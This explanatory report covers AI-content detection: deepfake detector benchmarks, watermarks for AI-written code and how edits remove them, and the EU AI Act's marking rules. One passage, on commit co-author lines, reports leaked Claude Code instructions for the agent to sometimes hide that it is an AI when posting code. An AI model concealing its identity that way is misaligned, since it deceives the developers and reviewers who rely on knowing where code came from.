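Researchers have often tested detectors on fakes that they or their colleagues generated for the purpose. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses media that people came across in 2024 and suspected was fake. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking site popular with journalists, and some came from posts on X that other users had flagged. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The researchers included images and videos only if they showed realistic faces. The collection is probably harder to classify than an average social media feed, because people often submitted items that they could not judge themselves.

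Seven people labelled the items. They searched for the original source, consulted fact-checkers' articles and looked for signs such as lips that did not match the voice. They left out any item they could not classify. If the source of a recording was unclear, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. As Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, this rule makes the audio labels agree more with existing detectors, so the results may overstate how accurate commercial detectors are on audio.

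The main comparison covered nine open detectors, three for each medium, and 22 commercial models from seven companies. Each AUC is an average for three detectors:

| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open detectors on earlier test sets, AUC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The same detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, AUC | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Best open detector after further training, accuracy | 75% | 86% | 69% |
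| Best commercial detector, accuracy | 78% | 89% | 82% |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the open detectors had become almost useless. The paper reports average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores it lists give a fall of about 41%.

For the third row, the researchers trained the open detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. This brought the best open video and audio detectors close to the commercial ones, which suggests that much of the commercial advantage comes from better training data. Image detectors gained little, probably because there were too few images to learn from.

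In a collection where roughly 63% of the images were fake, the best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the real images. At the same rates, if 1% of a newsroom's pictures were fake, only about 40% of the detector's flags would be correct.

Ready-made video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake. Even after further training, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on speech with background music, and they missed many more fakes. This is a serious weakness because forgers commonly add music.

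Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because two labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. But two labellers can agree on an item and both be wrong. The labellers could also look up where an item came from, while the detectors had only the file.

### After an upload to Facebook, X or Telegram

Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded 60,000 real and AI-generated images to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. X and Telegram each used a fixed JPEG quality, 87 and 85, while Facebook's varied from 61 to 92 depending on the picture. All three also shrank large images. Facebook did the most damage. These are averages over eight generators and two collections of real photographs for five of the detectors:

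| Detector | AI images caught, original | AI images caught, from Facebook | Real images flagged, original | Real images flagged, from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-D (uses CLIP) | 93% | 88% | 3% | 11% |
| P2G (uses CLIP) | 91% | 54% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| R50-ND (pixel traces) | 79% | 81% | Under 1% | 8% |
| MISLNet (pixel traces) | 61% | 76% | 2% | 58% |
| NPR (pixel traces) | 60% | 6% | 1% | Under 1% |

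NPR compares neighbouring pixels in two-by-two blocks, the scale of the copying pattern described above. After images were uploaded to Facebook, it classified almost all of them as real. MISLNet detected more AI images after the upload than before, but only because it labelled most images as AI-generated, including most of the real ones.

The results for smaller images help to confirm the cause. X does not alter images of up to 768 by 768 pixels, and NPR's results hardly changed for the two generators whose images were within that limit. For Stable Diffusion XL, whose images are larger, NPR's detection rate fell from 100% to 62%.

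Training on compressed images seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee good results. CLIP-D and R50-ND were trained this way and held up fairly well, while P2G was not and lost much of its accuracy. However, MISLNet was also trained on compressed images and did not hold up well.

Reposting may reduce detection rates even more for video. Liang and colleagues simulated the processing a clip goes through as it spreads on social media. Across five set-ups, detectors built on multimodal models caught an average of 46% of AI clips before this processing and 1.4% after it.

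### Fake news pictures of 2026

A test from October 2026 used images that had circulated with claims about public events or in advertising. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, each with evidence of its origin, such as a fact-check or the creator's own admission. They added 638 real photographs of similar subjects and tested 24 systems:

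| Systems | AI images caught | Real photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Six multimodal models trained for forensics | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| Eight general multimodal models | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| The best of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 2% | 79% |

Each of the ten image detectors did worse on this test collection than its average on eight others. Their AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, also fell, so a poorly chosen threshold can't fully explain the drop.

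Small edits were hardest to catch. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. Yu and colleagues had 20 such pairs of original and edited images, and in 17 of them most systems accepted both versions. Most of an edited picture still comes from the camera, so a detector that gives one result for the whole image has little evidence of the edit to use.

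General models can use knowledge about the world as well as traces in the pixels. The Chinese model Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly because the sign had survived that wildfire, while GPT-5.6 accepted the picture because the lighting and terrain looked right. The models also read captions and visible logos. When the researchers cropped 126 images to remove surrounding material, the share that the general models caught fell by 13 percentage points on average, while most of the image detectors improved. A forger could therefore take away one of a chatbot's best clues by removing a visible logo.

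Some of the general models may also have had an unfair advantage. Yu and colleagues warn that models may have been exposed to the circulating images before, and fact-checks of those images could also have been in the training data. In everyday use, chatbots can mislead people even about well-known fakes. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false content circulating online, including AI-generated images, and more than one gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published its fact-checks.

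### Video detectors and chatbots

Detectors have mostly done poorly in tests on recent video generators. *RobustSora* (2025) measured accuracies of 72–76% for three specialised detectors on a collection that included videos from Sora 2 and Kling. The same detectors typically scored 90% or more on their original tests. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) describes a detector that combines individual frames, frequency patterns and motion. It reached 86% on one generator outside its training data but did poorly on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. The EBU had mixed results with a demonstration version of Nvidia's detector, which scores each frame and the whole video.

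Liang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on footage of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave nine generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips and a description of what happened next. Some companies' safety filters rejected part of the requests, which left 16,056 AI clips. They saved all the clips with the same compression method, so that detectors could not simply learn to recognise a file type.

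Seven conventional detectors had scored AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier public tests. On the new clips, their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught about 3–8% of the AI clips, hardly better than flagging 5% of all clips at random. The real first frame does not seem to explain these results, because the average AUC was even lower, at 0.33, when one generator worked from text alone. At that AUC, the detectors usually scored the real clip as more artificial than the AI one.

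The researchers also asked ten multimodal models to judge the clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Its accuracy ranged from 54% on clips from Seedance 2.0 to 75% on those from LTX, an open generator. GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99% of the real clips but caught only 3–4% of the AI ones. When the researchers asked it for a numerical rating, its AUC was 0.62, so its ratings separated real clips from AI ones somewhat better than its verdicts did.

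A chatbot's verdict on whether a video is AI-generated can depend more on the wording of the question than on the video. A small version of the Qwen model flagged 85% of AI clips when asked for a simple verdict, but only 5.5% when asked to assess several aspects first. Newer models may do better, as they have with text, but users can't judge how reliable a chatbot's answer is by how confident it sounds.

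### How well people do

People who watched the same collection of clips recognised 69% of the AI clips from the four open generators but only 53% of those from the five commercial ones. They recognised 41% of the clips from Seedance 2.0. Labelling half of all clips "AI" at random would catch 50% of the AI clips, so the results for the commercial generators are poor unless the viewers rarely labelled real clips as AI.

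Detection tools give viewers little help with convincing AI clips. Liang and colleagues picked out 633 AI clips that all five reviewers had called real. On these, Gemini's balanced accuracy was about 55%, and the conventional detectors had an average AUC of 0.475.

Dell'Anna and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings about faces and voices. A 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid found synthetic faces indistinguishable from real ones and more trustworthy. A 2024 study by Barrington and Farid found that people are poorly equipped to detect cloned voices.

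### Deezer's labels for AI music

Deezer, the Paris-based music-streaming service, has used a detector on its whole platform since 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had found more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and excluded them from recommendations. It had also tagged over 14 million albums, and it planned to let users hide such music from their searches by the end of the year.

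The share of new daily tracks that Deezer flags as AI-generated passed 50% in July 2026 (Europa Press, *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%*, 2026), reaching 90,000 tracks a day (RTL, *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour*, 2026). People listen to little of this music, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026). Deezer announced that it would remove AI tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months.

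The company told RTL that it filters out 99.9% of AI music. At that rate, about 90 of the 90,000 AI tracks uploaded each day would get past the filter. For musicians, the false positive rate matters more, because a wrongly tagged song disappears from recommendations. If AI tracks make up just over half of uploads, people upload almost 90,000 human-made tracks a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% would mean nearly 90 of them are wrongly tagged each day, and a rate of 1% would mean nearly 900.

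Deezer can measure how much AI music its detector catches only on tracks whose origin it already knows. As with text, if the detector missed tracks from a new generator, the published share of AI uploads would be too low. But a streaming service receives tracks directly from uploaders, so it may have cleaner files than a fact-checker who finds a clip after several reposts.

Listeners often don't know that their playlists contain AI music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) polled 9,000 people in eight countries and found that 74% of streaming users did not think their playlists contained any fully AI-generated music. According to Deezer's own data, 57% of people do have some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% would be mistaken. This is weaker evidence than a listening test, since people can forget what is in a playlist, and the 57% depends on Deezer's detector being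 right.

In the same survey, 80% wanted labels on all AI music, including songs that a musician made with some help from AI. Deezer's new filter covers only fully generated music. Extending it to partly generated songs would raise the question of how much AI help warrants a label, which schools and publishers also face.

### The European code's verdict

Forensic detection might help AI companies recognise their own output after someone has stripped the marks. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* allows companies to offer it for this purpose, although its drafters judged it not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements, which include reliability and robustness. Until better methods appear, companies that use it may show the results only to verified experts.

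This verdict may be too harsh. Yu and colleagues also ran the detectors on older collections of social media images. One detector, OmniAID, had a balanced accuracy of 95–99% on three of them, compared with 63% on their own collection. The difference may be partly due to how researchers find the images. One of the three collections, for instance, took its AI images from accounts that openly share such work, while Yu and colleagues looked for pictures that people had used as evidence for a claim. OmniAID may therefore work well on much of the AI art that people post but miss the forgeries that matter most to a newsroom.

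A company also has an easier task than the developer of a general detector, because it needs to recognise only its own generators' output and can produce as many training examples as it wants. In tests by Dell'Anna and colleagues, R50-ND, which had been trained on Stable Diffusion XL images, still caught nearly all of that generator's images after they had been shared on Facebook, X or Telegram. But it also flagged 4% of real portraits and 11% of other real photographs from Facebook. At those rates, a million real photographs would produce between 40,000 and 110,000 false alarms.

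## Source code written by AI

Text watermarks and detectors also work on source code, but much less well than on prose. A program has to follow a strict grammar and produce the right result, so the model has few choices in how to write it, and programmers often change those few afterwards with automatic tools.

### The free choices in a short function

This function, in the programming language Python, computes the gap between the highest and lowest price in a list:

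```python
def price_range(prices):
    # Gap between the dearest and the cheapest item
    low = min(prices)
    high = max(prices)
    return high - low
```

The second line is a comment, which the computer ignores, so the model can word it almost any way. The model can also choose the four names, but only where each first appears. After writing `prices` in the first line, it has to repeat that name in the third and fourth. Those two lines could swap places, and the spaces around the minus sign are optional. Almost everything else is fixed. The program doesn't run without the colon, and `low - high` gives the wrong answer.

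Apart from the comment, the function has 22 words and symbols, and only the first uses of the four names offer much choice. Suppose a green-list watermark turns all four green, and half of the other 18 are green by chance. The total is then 13 green items, compared with 11 expected by chance, which gives a z of only about 0.85. A detector would need 22 such functions to reach a z of 4. If it could ignore the 18 fixed items, four functions would be enough.

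### Watermarks for high-entropy tokens

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) presents a watermark called SWEET, which applies the green-list rule to a token only if the entropy just before it is above a threshold. The detector recomputes the entropy and counts green tokens only at those positions. It therefore needs a language model, and preferably the original prompt, because the entropy depends on both. A general-purpose prompt can replace an unknown one, but detection becomes less accurate.

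The researchers tested SWEET with StarCoder, an open model for code, on three collections of Python problems. Each problem comes with tests that show whether a program works. The table compares SWEET with the original green-list watermark, at settings where both had an AUROC above 0.9 and a false positive rate below 5%:

| Collection | Working programs, no watermark | Working programs, green list | Working programs, SWEET | Detected, green list | Detected, SWEET |
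|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 65% | 84% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% | 72% | 55% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% | 79% | 65% |

SWEET broke far fewer programs, but on DS-1000 it still broke more than a quarter of the working ones. A false positive rate near 5% would also be much too high to justify accusing a student of cheating.

Watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities on average, as Claude's does, avoid this damage but leave very little signal in code. Lee and colleagues tested one such scheme, and its AUROC on the three collections was between 0.49 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. When they made the model choose more randomly, the AUROC rose to about 0.74, but only 19.3% of the HumanEval programs worked. The randomness caused most of those failures, since unmarked programs did no better at that setting.

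Anthropic describes the same limit for Claude. The watermark isn't applied where a different token would break the code, so code generally carries less of it than other text. It can still influence arbitrary choices, such as those in comments, so a heavily commented program from Claude may be detectable even if the same program without comments is not.

Hiding a message in code, such as a number that identifies the model, is harder than hiding a yes-or-no signal. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) compared five watermarks that each hide eight bits. Without a watermark, 22% of the programs from the model CodeLlama worked. Four earlier watermarks reduced this to between 2% and 9%. The paper's new watermark kept it at almost 20%, partly by influencing the model less at keywords, operators and spaces when a stronger influence would override the model's first choice.

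### Watermarks made by equivalent rewrites

Another approach is to rewrite the program into an equivalent one after the model has finished. For example, the last three lines of the function above could become `return max(prices) - min(prices)`. A watermark can treat one version as a 0 and the other as a 1.

*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for places in a program where such a rewrite is possible, and for variables that can be renamed. Its key is a set of equations. One might require that the first, third and fourth places contain an even number of 1s. The software chooses rewrites that satisfy the equations, and the detector checks whether they hold. The names and the rewrites carry the same information, so one can survive an edit that destroys the other.

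This watermark preserves function much better than methods that change the model's choices. Its average detection accuracy was 99.2%, and it lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by at most 0.14 percentage points. In the same evaluation, SWEET, which changes the model's choices, lowered that share from 50.4% to 42.8% on the MBPP benchmark. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove that two programs behave identically in every case.

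Many programs are too short or simple for this kind of watermark. In a trial with a seven-bit code, MATRIX could mark only 361 of 760 programs, and an earlier method, ACW, could mark only three.

### Formatting, renaming and refactoring

Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), in *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, tested how well watermarks withstand simple edits that leave a program's function intact. They used Meta's LLaMA-7B model and two watermarks, the original green-list scheme and Unigram, which uses the same green list for every token. Single functions were so short that the detector caught fewer than 30% of them, so the researchers checked three at a time. They applied each type of edit five times:

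| Edit | Detected, green list | Detected, Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Renaming | 57% | 20% |
| Adding print statements | 58% | 32% |
| Adding code that never runs | 38% | 1% |
| Wrapping statements in error handling | 22% | 11% |
| A mixture of these | 34% | 14% |

Unigram was designed to withstand editing, and its fixed green list does help with that in prose. In this test, however, Unigram did worse than the ordinary green list after every type of edit.

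Renaming damages a watermark so much because one decision changes every place where the name appears. Names also make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens, as Lee and colleagues found when they renamed all the variables in programs marked with SWEET and its AUROC fell to about 0.8. Comments also allow plenty of choice in wording, and *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that deleting them significantly weakens SWEET.

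Watermarks made by rewriting can withstand these edits better. After renaming, MATRIX, by Nie and colleagues, still caught 96–99% of marked programs, compared with 72% for ACW and 21% for SWEET. It caught 92–98% after a tool had refactored the code (reorganised it without changing what it does). Running Black, a program that gives Python code a standard layout, barely affected MATRIX, but the other two did badly. ACW uses some formatting choices as part of its mark, and SWEET's detector could no longer track the tokens when the spacing changed. Many programmers run a formatter automatically, so a watermark that can't survive one may disappear before anyone checks the code.

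Hidden messages are more fragile than a simple mark. With the model OpenCoder, Xu and colleagues' detector read 80% of the bits correctly in unedited programs and 64% after rewrites of loops, conditions and similar structures, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors were independent, the whole eight-bit message would be correct in about 17% of the unedited programs and 3% of the rewritten ones. The researchers had trained the system on the same kinds of edits, so unfamiliar ones might do more damage.

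### Rewriting by another AI model

A programmer may ask a second AI system to tidy up or speed up a program without meaning to hide its origin. The rewrite changes names, structure and comments all at once. MATRIX's detection rate fell to 54% on HumanEval and 51% on MBPP after GPT-4o rewrote the watermarked programs.

In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a watermark to survive rewriting by language models. In each round, a language model searched for instructions that produced more damaging rewrites, and the researchers then retrained the watermark to resist them. They tested the watermark on rewrites by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted only programs that still worked. The average AUROC was 0.74, compared with about 0.97 for code that had not been rewritten. The detector caught 46% of the programs rewritten by MiMo-V2.5-Pro, one of the five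 models, at a false positive rate of almost 5%. Two earlier watermarks of the same type caught 41% and 36%.

The false positive rate is high partly because the message is short. This watermark hides four bits, and its detector reports a match only if all four are right. Four random bits match a given message one time in 16, or about 6%. A longer message would reduce accidental matches, but hiding it requires more places in the program.

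### Minifying, compiling and translating

Websites often use minifiers, which make a program load faster by removing its comments and spacing and shortening its names. A token-based watermark has most of its signal in those parts of the code. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) examined obfuscators, which make code hard to read without changing what it does, and found that they reduced detection of such watermarks to nearly the level of guessing. Minifiers make some of the same changes, so they probably do serious damage to the watermarks too.

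Compiling turns source code into instructions for a processor, discarding comments and layout and often reorganising the program to make it faster. *DuCodeMark* (2026) studied two marks that identify collections of training code through changed names, unused code and equivalent rewrites. Compiling a program and then reconstructing its source effectively erased both marks. *DuCodeMark* puts part of its own mark in quoted text inside the program, which this process largely preserves. These marks protect datasets and do not identify a model's output, but an output watermark that uses similar rewrites would face the same problem.

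Translating code into another programming language replaces its keywords and punctuation, and often its structure. A watermark based on token sequences should therefore disappear almost completely, as it does when someone translates prose. Some names and comments may carry over, but the tokens around them would differ.

A large project can also carry a mark in the arrangement of its parts. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) describes a method that hides 64 bits in the choice of where each definition goes. In tests on three large Python projects, including the web framework Django, renaming every local variable or adding unused code damaged none of the bits. But the method identifies parts by the names of files and top-level definitions, so changing those names can affect the mark. It also can't help a teacher who has only one function to check, because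 a function copied out of the project no longer shows where it was placed.

### Detectors trained on code

Without a watermark, a detector has to recognise AI code by its style. Detectors built for prose are poorly suited to this. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPTZero had an AUROC of 0.52 on HumanEval, though it reached 0.89 on longer programs. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) applied seven text detectors to code and also found significant problems, which it attributes to differences in grammar and meaning between code and ordinary language.

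Detectors trained on code can do well on familiar material but often fail elsewhere. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, assembled two million examples in nine programming languages, with AI code from 77 models. For the main test, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++. They then added new languages, such as PHP and JavaScript, and new kinds of program, namely research code and general-purpose software. They measured the results by macro-F1, which combines the share of AI and human programs recognised with the share of verdicts that are right. A perfect detector scores 1:

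| Test material | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar kind of program, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar kind of program, new language | 0.42 |
| New kind of program, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New kind of program, new language | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the full test, and no detector trained for the task did better. The kind of program affected scores more than the programming language did, probably because conventions differ so much between kinds of program. Research code, for example, often has long explanatory comments, while solutions to algorithm problems have few. The researchers used standard training settings and weren't trying to build the best possible detector, so a specialised product might do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025 with no special training for the task, scored 0.62 on a sample when asked to reason step by step.

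The detectors also made the more harmful kind of error, labeling human code as AI-written. All of them mislabeled certain human programs, while every AI program was identified by at least one detector. The mislabeled programs had no obvious signs of AI style, but they differed from the human code in the training data.

Orel and colleagues tested detectors on code from models that were not in the training data, but only on identifying the company or family behind the code. The average score was 0.15 for familiar models and 0.05, no better than guessing, for new members of the same families. Telling AI code from human code may be easier. On CodeMirage, an earlier benchmark that Orel and colleagues cite, trained detectors scored above 0.8 with new models. The two benchmarks use different data, but their results suggest that an unfamiliar kind of program can be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar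 model.

Mixed authorship is a problem for code detectors too. In a separate test with four categories, the best detector classified 58% of the programs written jointly by people and AI as entirely AI-generated.

### Measuring how much code AI writes

In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how much AI-written code programmers publish on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. They started with about 4,000 Python functions written by people, many of them from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. These pairs served the same purpose as Pangram's "mirrors". They built the classifier on GraphCodeBERT, a model that analyses a function's text and how data moves between its variables. Its AUC was 0.964 on functions it had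 not been trained on.

The version published in *Science*, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, and describes the country's lead as shrinking. The 2025 preprint gave these estimates for December 2024:

| Country | Share of Python functions written by AI |
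|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

These figures cover only public Python projects. The estimate for China may be distorted because many programmers there use another site, Gitee. The AI examples in the training data came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the classifier might miss code from later models. The estimates also don't separate code that AI wrote alone from code it helped with. *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, describes the functions as created "with the support of AI systems".

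The researchers corrected the share of flagged functions for the classifier's errors, using the same formula as for AI-written peer reviews, but this formula can't correct the verdict on a single function. A detector with an AUC of 0.964 might, for example, catch 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flag 10% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 29% of the functions, about 79% of those flagged would be AI-written. At the Chinese share of 11.7%, only 54% would be.

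A whole file contains more evidence than a single function, but also more chances for error. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of human-written functions, a file with 20 of them would have two false flags on average and an 88% chance of at least one. There could be many more if the programmer's natural style resembles AI code. A flagged function in one file is therefore weak evidence about who wrote it.

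### Co-author lines in commits

Some coding agents, AI systems that can edit and save a project's files, add a line to the commit message naming the agent as co-author. Researchers can search for these lines without judging the code's style. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found commits attributed to 29 AI tools in 6,699 GitHub repositories, which are online folders for software projects. It then examined the quality of about 302,600 commits from five tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor.

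Programmers also declare their use of AI. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (2025) collected 613 pieces of code that developers had declared to be AI-generated, from 586 repositories. ChatGPT accounted for 336 and Copilot for 257. The study found none from Code Llama, though some developers may still have used that model.

Records like these are useful for studying code that is known to involve AI, but they can't show how common such code is. When someone copies a function from a chatbot into a file, no co-author line is added automatically. A programmer can also turn the line off or delete it, perhaps because the project forbids AI code or because an employer might think less of the work. If someone copies the code into another project, the old commit messages don't come with it.

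The toolmaker may also have reasons to omit the record that AI wrote the code. According to Newser's *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool*, developers who studied leaked files from Anthropic's Claude Code found instructions for the agent to sometimes hide that it is an AI when it posts code.

Even a genuine co-author line gives little information about who wrote which code, because it applies to the whole commit. That commit may contain an agent's new function, a person's corrections to it and a formatter's changes to every file. Anyone can also type such a line by hand, just as anyone can rewrite ordinary photo metadata.

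### Source code and the European marking duty

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the outputs that its guidelines place outside AI companies' duty to mark AI content. The page gives no reason. One possible justification is that the law requires marks to be effective, reliable and robust, while the watermarks tested on code so far either break some programs or often disappear when another model rewrites the code.

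Companies have handled the exclusion differently. Mistral leaves source code unmarked, while Anthropic watermarks it wherever the code could be written in more than one way. The Commission's page does not mention comments, which are ordinary prose inside a program and the easiest part to mark.

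## The European Union's marking rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes two groups responsible for showing that content came from AI. Providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems under their own name, must mark what the systems produce so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems, must tell their audience that deepfakes and some published texts were made with AI. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) sets out practical measures for meeting these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission reads the law, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

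### Marks for software and labels for people

Article 50(2), the providers' duty, covers text, images, audio and video. A mark alone doesn't satisfy it, because people who come across the content also need a way to detect the mark. Marking and detection together must pass four tests:

| Test | What it requires | How the code assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can tell the system's output from other content | Whether people can reach the detector and understand its result |
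| Reliable | The detector is accurate on unaltered content | Error rates on samples of varied length, size and subject |
| Robust | It stays accurate after ordinary changes and attacks | The same error rates after such changes |
| Interoperable | Detection works across companies, whatever marks they use | Whether the company supports a shared way to reach detectors |

The Act requires all this only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

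Article 50(4) requires deployers to use labels that people can notice without any tool, so a watermark doesn't count. It covers deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered pictures, video or sound that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "real" broadly enough that a convincing picture of a person who doesn't exist can be a deepfake, though a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. The code offers a free icon with the letters "AI" for visual content. Art and satire can use a more discreet notice. AI-written text needs a label only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, and it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

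Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that under the two duties a fully AI-written article can appear without a label, while Claude's watermark also flags text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking. Claude also marks translations, which the Commission's guidelines exempt. A watermark in an unlabelled text is therefore not evidence that the publisher broke the law.

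### Three deadlines

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking content. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that this group included most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer. Deployers did not get this extension. Nobody has to mark content generated before 2 August, so a large amount of unmarked AI material will stay in circulation.

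Since the grace period ended, providers of older systems have also risked fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and national authorities supervise most others.

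The third date, 2 February 2027, is in the code, not the Act. By then, the companies that signed the code must make their watermark detectors interoperable.

### The code as an engineering specification

The number of marks depends on the form of the output:

| Output | Marks required |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDF or Word | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Free-form text, such as a chat answer, of 200 tokens or more | A watermark |
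| Free-form text under 200 tokens | None |
| Output that can't leave a closed device, such as a car's navigation system | One layer, which can be metadata |

A chatbot's answer needs only a watermark in a chat window, but if the chatbot exports it as a Word document, the file needs signed metadata as well. Fingerprints and logs are optional and can't replace these marks. A company may use a different technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well.

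Detectors must be free, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Regulators, journalists, researchers and schools never have to pay. Detectors for content that the public may see must generally be open to the public. The code lets companies limit detectors for free-form text to verified experts until the technology improves, because text watermarks are less reliable and a wrong result could mislead people. Every detector must show whether its result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, and the company must delete the submitted content immediately after the check.

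The code also lists ordinary changes that marks should survive:

- changes to the content in place, such as compression, a new file format, a screenshot or the replacement of words
- changes that shift its parts, such as cropping, changing the speed of a recording, paraphrasing, or translating a text into another language and back
- a detour through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a page, or filming a screen.

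Companies must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying. The requirement applies to all the marks together, so a company can still meet it if a screenshot destroys the metadata, as long as the watermark remains.

The code sets no minimum score for any of this. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their systems against their own, which makes the results hard to compare. Mistral and OpenAI, for instance, use different false positive rates. A fixed standard would be hard to set at present. Word replacement is on the list of ordinary changes, but OpenAI's detector misses most texts once a quarter of the words have changed. A rule requiring 90% detection after such editing would exclude this watermark, and perhaps every text watermark now in use. Without a minimum score, though, a weak watermark can comply if its maker shows that nothing much better was feasible.

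### One hundred detectors for one model

Metadata already has an open standard in Content Credentials, but each company's watermark needs its own detector. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies that offer the same open model, such as DeepSeek, each with its own secret key. Someone checking a post would have to try 100 detectors.

Under the code, companies can run a shared detector, adopt a standard method that lets one checking tool query many detectors, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable signal that shows which detector to use.

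A tool that queried all 100 detectors would save people time but increase false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, about 63% of human texts would set off at least one. To keep the total at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. A signpost avoids this problem by directing the check to a single detector. But if anyone can read the signpost, an attacker can also tell when it is gone. In text, the signpost and the watermark would also have to share the limited choice of words.

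### What the guidelines exclude

Providers don't have to mark single words, captions, messages that only machines read, or source code, including the comments in it. Even so, OpenAI's new watermark covers code as well as text, according to Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Film and game studios need to mark only the final product. Technical documents can stay unmarked if only a limited number of professionals inside the companies concerned will use them.

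The exemption for editing affects more people. These examples show where the Commission draws the line:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar or translating a text | Summarising a text, or rewriting it in a way that changes its style and meaning |
| Removing red-eye or blurring faces | Replacing a face |
| Reducing noise in a recording | Imitating a particular person's voice |

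Many requests fall between these examples. Someone who asks a chatbot to "improve" a letter may get back the same letter with two commas corrected, or a new letter, and the provider would have to judge each answer to know whether it must be marked. Marking every answer is simpler, but it also marks work that the law treats as human.

### Who signed, and who complied by December

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Signatories of the providers' section include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs (which makes image generators), Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Apple, Midjourney or xAI.

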